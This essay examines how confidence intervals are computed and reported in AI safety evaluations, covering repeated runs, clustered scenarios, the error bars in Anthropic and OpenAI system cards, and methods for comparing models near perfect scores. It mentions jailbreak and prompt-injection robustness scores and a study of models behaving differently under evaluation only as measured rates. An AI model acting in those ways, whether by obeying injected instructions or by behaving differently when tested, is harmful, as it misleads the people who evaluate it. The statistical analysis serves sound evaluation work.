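Sampling several replies to each prompt also creates clusters. Indeed, the job-search company, published a simulation in July 2026 that compared ways of bootstrapping such data. The simulated model had an accuracy of 0.70 on 200 prompts. Each setting had 2,000 trials with 5,000 resamples, and these are the shares of 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy:

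| What the bootstrap resamples | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompts with all their runs | 95.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| Prompts, then runs within each prompt | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Prompts, then one run from each | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The majority answer for each prompt | 95.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Resampling whole prompts works because the prompts are the independent units. Resampling the runs as well counts their randomness roughly twice. Scoring the majority answer doesn't work because its accuracy differs from that of a single reply. On a safety test, it would hide failures. If each reply independently fails 5% of the time, the majority of three fails only 0.7% of the time.

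The correlation in this simulation was only 0.025, which exaggerates the differences between the first three methods. The simulation also used an accuracy of 0.70, so it provides little evidence about coverage near the ceiling.

Real correlations can be much higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two versions of the instructions. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, and on average about 80% of problems had five passes or five failures. This correlation explains why pooling the runs makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems. The design effect predicts that the correct interval is 1.99 times as wide as the pooled one, and Zhou and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.05. They resampled runs as well as problems, but at this correlation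 the double counting adds less than 3% to the width.

With $k$ runs per prompt, the interval's width relative to a single run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}},$$

which never falls below $\sqrt\rho$. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14%. Adding new prompts has no such limit. Miller also warns against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random replies are, just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour.

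How much repeated runs add to a safety test depends on how the failures arise. If a model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, the runs are independent, and ten runs on each of 100 prompts are as informative as single runs on 1,000 prompts. If it always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, the extra runs add nothing. When all 1,000 runs pass, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 0.4% in the first case and 3.6% in the second, and the evaluator cannot tell from the data which case applies.

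### Tests with only a few scenarios

Drawing a test's problems from only a few sources can leave its confidence intervals too narrow. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studied this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems generated from templates. As the number of templates fell, the true spread of the score tripled but the ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so its coverage dropped from 99% to 54%. Multiplying the width by the square root of the design effect raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. This correction used a correlation taken from earlier results, so a developer with data from older models could do the same.

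*Beyond Detection* (2026) tests how well models resist social engineering, using 20 families of scenarios. It correctly resamples whole families, keeping all the variants of each one together. But with only 20 families, the bootstrap still tends to understate the upper limit on the failure rate when scores are near the ceiling. If a model failed every variant in one family and none in the others, the bootstrap's upper limit would be 15%, while the exact limit for one failure in 20 is 24.9%.

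Fitting a logistic model to each resample can fail. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tried this with 20 items and 84 replies per item. In its analysis of harmful replies, which were rare, 26 of 1,000 refits failed, and the paper relied on an ordinary large-sample test instead.

Anthropic's test of influence operations has a similar structure, with ten conversations from each of sixteen scenarios. If all 160 conversations in such a test passed, treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 2.3% on the failure rate. A correlation of 0.5 within scenarios would raise the limit to 11.9%, and Korn and Graubard's factor for the small number of clusters would raise it to 13.7%. Counting each scenario as a single item would give 20.6%.

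## What do the error bars in published safety reports show?

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, lists harmless response rates both on claude.ai with its system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model) and through the API (the interface for software developers) without one.

| Model | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 99.53% (± 0.08%) |
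| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 98.54% (± 0.14%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15%) | 99.20% (± 0.07%) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | 99.54% (± 0.07%) |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20%) | not available |

Anthropic also tested how often the models refuse acceptable requests about sensitive topics. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of them on the API and 0.34% (± 0.06%) on claude.ai. The 0% has no error bar, and neither do the scores of exactly 0% or 100% in the tables for individual risk areas.

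The harmful requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the chapter on these tests, Anthropic does not define "±", give the number of prompts behind the overall rates, or explain how it calculated the error bars. It describes the methods as largely similar to those in its July card for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 already has a successor, Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the newer model's card.

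### Is "±" a standard error or a 95% interval?

The election test provides the best clue because Anthropic gives the number of prompts, 300 harmful and 300 harmless. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, scored 99.67% (± 0.66%) on the harmful ones. That is one failure in 300, which gives a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, half the published error bar.

Student's t, which uses a multiplier of 1.968 for 300 scores, fits even better. It gives 0.66 for one failure and 0.93 for two, and 0.93 is the error bar for Fable 5's two refusals of harmless election prompts. A multiplier of 1.96 would give 0.65 and 0.92 after rounding. So the "±" in this table is almost certainly half the width of a 95% t interval.

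Tables without a sample size allow a weaker check. With $k$ failures in $n$ pass/fail scores,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n^2(n-1)}}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt k}{n}\;\le\;\frac kn .$$

The standard error cannot exceed the observed failure rate. For child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%) on the API and 99.98% (± 0.05%) on claude.ai. Both error bars are larger than the corresponding failure rates of 0.10% and 0.02%, so neither can be a single standard error.

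The same is true of a test with longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Fable 5.1 scored 94% (± 7%) on claude.ai. The scores and error bars of all five models in that test fit 95% t intervals based on either 50 or 100 conversations. Fable 5.1's score would be 47 out of 50 conversations.

### The sample sizes behind the overall rates

If $h$ is the half-width of a standard 95% interval for independent pass/fail scores, the number of scores is

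$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2\hat p\,(1-\hat p).$$

For 99.53% (± 0.08%), this gives about 28,000 responses and 130 failures. Because Anthropic rounded the error bar, the number of responses could be anywhere from 25,000 to 32,000. If 0.08% were a standard error, there would be about 7,300 responses.

The larger number fits the rest of the card better. The error bars for disordered eating, one of the 16 policy areas, imply about 1,700 responses, and 16 areas of that size would total about 27,000.

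On the API, the error bars imply about 26,000 responses for Fable 5 and 27,000 for Mythos 5, but 53,000 for Opus 5 and 55,000 for Sonnet 5. Anthropic pools results with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the reply) when users can choose between the two, which would explain the doubling. The doubling also suggests that the calculation treats all responses as independent. Two replies to the same prompt tend to agree, so an interval that allowed for this would have narrowed less. If the same prompts were translated into the seven languages, with a correlation of 0.5 between translations, the correct error bar for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai would be about ± 0.16%.

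Fable 5.1's API result does not fit the pattern. Its error bar of ± 0.73% implies only about 3,600 responses, whereas 27,000 responses would give ± 0.27%. Anthropic does not explain the difference. The test was probably not much smaller, since the disordered eating results imply nearly the same number of responses for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5. Anthropic may have calculated the error bar differently or misprinted it.

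The missing error bars matter more, because two scores of 0% can look identical in print but have very different upper limits. On claude.ai, the refusal rate of 0.34% (± 0.06%) implies about 36,000 responses. If the API test was about the same size, its 0% refusal rate has a two-sided exact upper limit of about 0.01%. In the election test, 0% means no refusals in 300 prompts, so the upper limit is 1.2%, about 120 times as high.

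### Where a transform changes the published interval

A reader can put a published error bar on the logit scale without knowing the sample size, because the delta method only needs the half-width:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\;\pm\;\frac{h}{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)} .$$

Converting the ends back gives these intervals for Fable 5.1 (Mythos 5.1 in the election test):

| Test | Published | Standard interval | Logit interval |
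|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests, claude.ai | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 99.45% to 99.61% | 99.44% to 99.60% |
| Disordered eating, claude.ai | 99.43% (± 0.36%) | 99.07% to 99.79% | 98.93% to 99.70% |
| Child safety, API | 99.90% (± 0.15%) | 99.75% to 100.05% | 99.55% to 99.98% |
| Elections, API | 99.67% (± 0.66%) | 99.01% to 100.33% | 97.60% to 99.96% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations, claude.ai | 94% (± 7%) | 87% to 101% | 82% to 98% |

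With 130 failures, the transform moves the ends of the interval by about 0.01 percentage points, too little to justify using it. With one failure, it lowers the bottom end by 1.4 points. Part of that drop occurs because logit intervals are usually too wide, but the Wilson and exact intervals for one failure in 300 also start lower than the published one, at 98.1% and 98.2%. The published interval just excludes a true rate of 99%, even though a model with that rate would have at most one failure in 20% of such tests.

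Breaking the results down by language and policy area would make the problem worse. If 28,000 responses were spread evenly, each language would have 4,000 and each combination of language and area would have 250. With a failure rate of 0.47% everywhere, a language would have about 19 failures, and the standard and logit intervals would differ by about 0.05 points at each end. Each combination would average 1.2 failures, and 31% of the 112 combinations would have none, so their standard intervals would have zero width.

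Suppose two of the 160 conversations in the influence operations test fail. The standard interval runs from 97.0% to 100.5% and the logit interval from 95.1% to 99.7%. If both failures come from the same scenario, the clustered standard error lowers the bottom of the logit interval to 92.0%, a drop of 3.1 points compared with 1.9 from the transform.

Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative. Many of the responses it counted as failures on the API discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A more lenient judge would give a higher score, and the error bar does not include the uncertainty from the choice of judge.

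### OpenAI's intervals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) labels some of its error bars. In a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training), brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The accompanying text does not give the number of prompts or the method used to calculate the intervals, so a reader cannot tell whether they are standard, Wilson or another type.

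OpenAI also reports two scores for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override the model's legitimate instructions. For malicious instructions hidden in outside content, such as a web page, the score rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79%. The score was 99.99% when the user directly tried to override higher-priority instructions. The text gives no interval for either score.

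The number of decimals in a reported rate implies a minimum number of queries. A rate that rounds to 99.99% requires at least about 6,700 queries, and one that rounds to 99.79% requires at least 466. But this minimum doesn't narrow the possible confidence intervals much. One failure in 466 queries and 100 failures in 47,600 both round to 99.79%, but the first has an exact interval that starts at 98.8%, while the second has an interval of 99.74% to 99.83%.

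That uncertainty grows when an attacker can try repeatedly. In a separate jailbreak test, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every one of a given number of attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99.79% of them would resist all 100 attempts in a series 81% of the time. Applying the same calculation to each end of the confidence interval would give a range of 77% to 84% if the 99.79% came from 100 failures in 47,600 queries, but 30% to 99% if it came from one failure in 466.

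OpenAI's comparisons with older models need similar care. The fixed jailbreaks came from attacker models instructed to defeat GPT models, so OpenAI expected its earlier models to score lower. To test whether the new model's robustness generalises, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which prompts are drawn from this pool, but not for the effect of how the pool was made. OpenAI warns that older models' scores on these prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

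### Unlabelled error bars on charts

Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticises charts whose error bars show one standard error on each side, often without a label. Readers tend to assume that these 68% intervals almost certainly contain the true value.

Arawjo's examples are mostly charts of capability results:

- Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system with standard errors.
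- Scale AI, a data company, published averages with an unexplained "±", which its full leaderboard calls only a "range".
- Anthropic described some error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without stating whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals.
- METR, an independent evaluator, was the only organisation Arawjo found that plotted labelled 95% intervals.

It is also unclear from the Anthropic label whether the error bars include the uncertainty about new problems. If the label is taken literally, they would leave it out, because resampling within problems varies only the replies.

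Anthropic's safety tables seem better than these charts, since their error bars behave like 95% intervals. Arawjo's complaint about labelling still applies to them, because readers should not have to reconstruct a t multiplier from an election test to find out what "±" means.

Even labelled 95% intervals can mislead readers who compare two models by eye. Arawjo notes that two bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, much stronger evidence than the usual threshold of 0.05 requires. If the touching bars show standard errors instead, the p-value is about 0.16, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

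Arawjo would replace the bars with shaded ones that are solid over the 95% interval and fade towards the ends of the 99% and 99.9% intervals. In experiments by Correll and Gleicher, viewers drew more accurate conclusions from similar plots. For scores near the ceiling, such a plot needs an interval method that handles perfect scores.

### Comparing two models near the ceiling

In its card for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, Anthropic describes the model's election results as slightly lower than Opus 5's "but within the margin of error". Readers may take this to mean that the two intervals overlap, which is a poor test of a difference because the error in a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate errors. For independent results with half-widths $h_A$ and $h_B$, the half-width of the difference is $\sqrt{h_A^2+h_B^2}$.

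On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% (± 0.06%) of acceptable requests and Opus 5 refused 0.47% (± 0.08%). The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is 0.13 points (± 0.10), which excludes zero. For harmful requests, Fable 5 leads Fable 5.1 by 0.01 points (± 0.11), so the data don't establish which of these top two models is better on that measure.

A difference in points can also hide how much safer one model is. Going from 99.0% to 99.5% halves the failures, while going from 50.0% to 50.5% hardly changes them. The odds ratio is more informative near the ceiling, where it is close to the ratio of the two failure rates. On the logit scale, its interval is

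$$\ln\frac{\hat p_A}{1-\hat p_A}-\ln\frac{\hat p_B}{1-\hat p_B}\;\pm\;\sqrt{w_A^2+w_B^2},\qquad w=\frac{h}{\hat p(1-\hat p)} .$$

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of harmful requests and Opus 5 on 1.46%. The odds of failure were 3.1 times as high for Opus 5, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 3.8 after converting back from the log scale with the exponential function. This calculation assumes the responses are independent.

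The logit formula breaks down if either model has a perfect score. Robert Newcombe's hybrid method of 1998 avoids the problem by starting from a separate interval for each model, $L_A$ to $U_A$ and $L_B$ to $U_B$. The interval for the difference $\hat p_A-\hat p_B$ then runs from

$$\hat p_A-\hat p_B-\sqrt{(\hat p_A-L_A)^2+(U_B-\hat p_B)^2}$$

to

$$\hat p_A-\hat p_B+\sqrt{(U_A-\hat p_A)^2+(\hat p_B-L_B)^2}.$$

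The lower end allows for A's true score being below its measured score and B's being above, so it uses the distance down from A's score and the distance up from B's. The upper end uses the other two distances. Newcombe used Wilson intervals, but the formula also works with back-transformed logit intervals and preserves their asymmetry.

In the suicide and self-harm conversations on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 scored 94% and Fable 5 scored 100%, which is consistent with 47 and 50 successes out of 50. The standard interval for the difference, which is calculated as if Fable 5's perfect score had no sampling error, is −12.6 to +0.6 points. Newcombe's interval is −16.2 to +2.1 points. If Fable 5.1 had failed once more, the standard interval would have excluded zero, but Newcombe's would still have included it.

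Bowyer and colleagues describe Newcombe's method as better than the standard interval but harder to implement and missing from standard software libraries. These are weak reasons to avoid it, because the formula needs only two intervals and two square roots. They instead recommend a Bayesian calculation that gives each pass rate a uniform prior, draws 2,000 values from each posterior distribution, and takes the middle 95% of the differences or odds ratios. The same draws give the probability that one model is safer, which is 94% for Fable 5 when the two models have 47 and 50 successes in 50.

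The simulations tested the methods on pairs of models that answered 3 to 100 questions independently, with each model's true pass rate drawn from a uniform distribution. In small tests, the standard interval for the difference covered the true value far too rarely. Intervals for the odds ratio based on Fisher's exact test covered it too often. The Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage for both quantities at every sample size, as they should when the priors match the simulation.

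Bowyer and colleagues did not include the logit interval for the odds ratio in their experiment, so their results do not show how it compares with the other intervals. The delta method gives an interval for odds ratios in large samples, although Bowyer and colleagues argue that the central limit theorem does not extend to odds ratios. They use the delta method themselves for another nonlinear score.

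### Using the same prompts for both models

Developers comparing two models usually give both the same prompts. If the models tend to fail on the same ones, a paired comparison is more precise because the shared failures cancel out. Suppose Model A fails 10 of 1,750 prompts and Model B fails 20, including eight that Model A also fails. Treating the results as independent gives an interval of −0.04 to 1.18 points for the difference in failure rates. The paired interval is 0.15 to 0.99 points, which excludes zero.

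Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired tests. For each question, they drew a pair of correlated normal variables and counted a positive value as a pass. The correlation averaged one third across the simulations. All the non-Bayesian methods performed badly in small tests. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation, and they consider the simpler unpaired version a reasonable alternative. As in the other experiment, the true pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so few simulated pairs had both rates near the ceiling.

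An exact test is simple with so few failures. In the example, A alone fails on two prompts and B alone fails on twelve. If the models were equally safe, each of these 14 failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time. The exact interval for B's share of these failures is 57% to 98%. Calculating it requires the number of prompts each model failed alone, but Anthropic's tables give only each model's overall rate.
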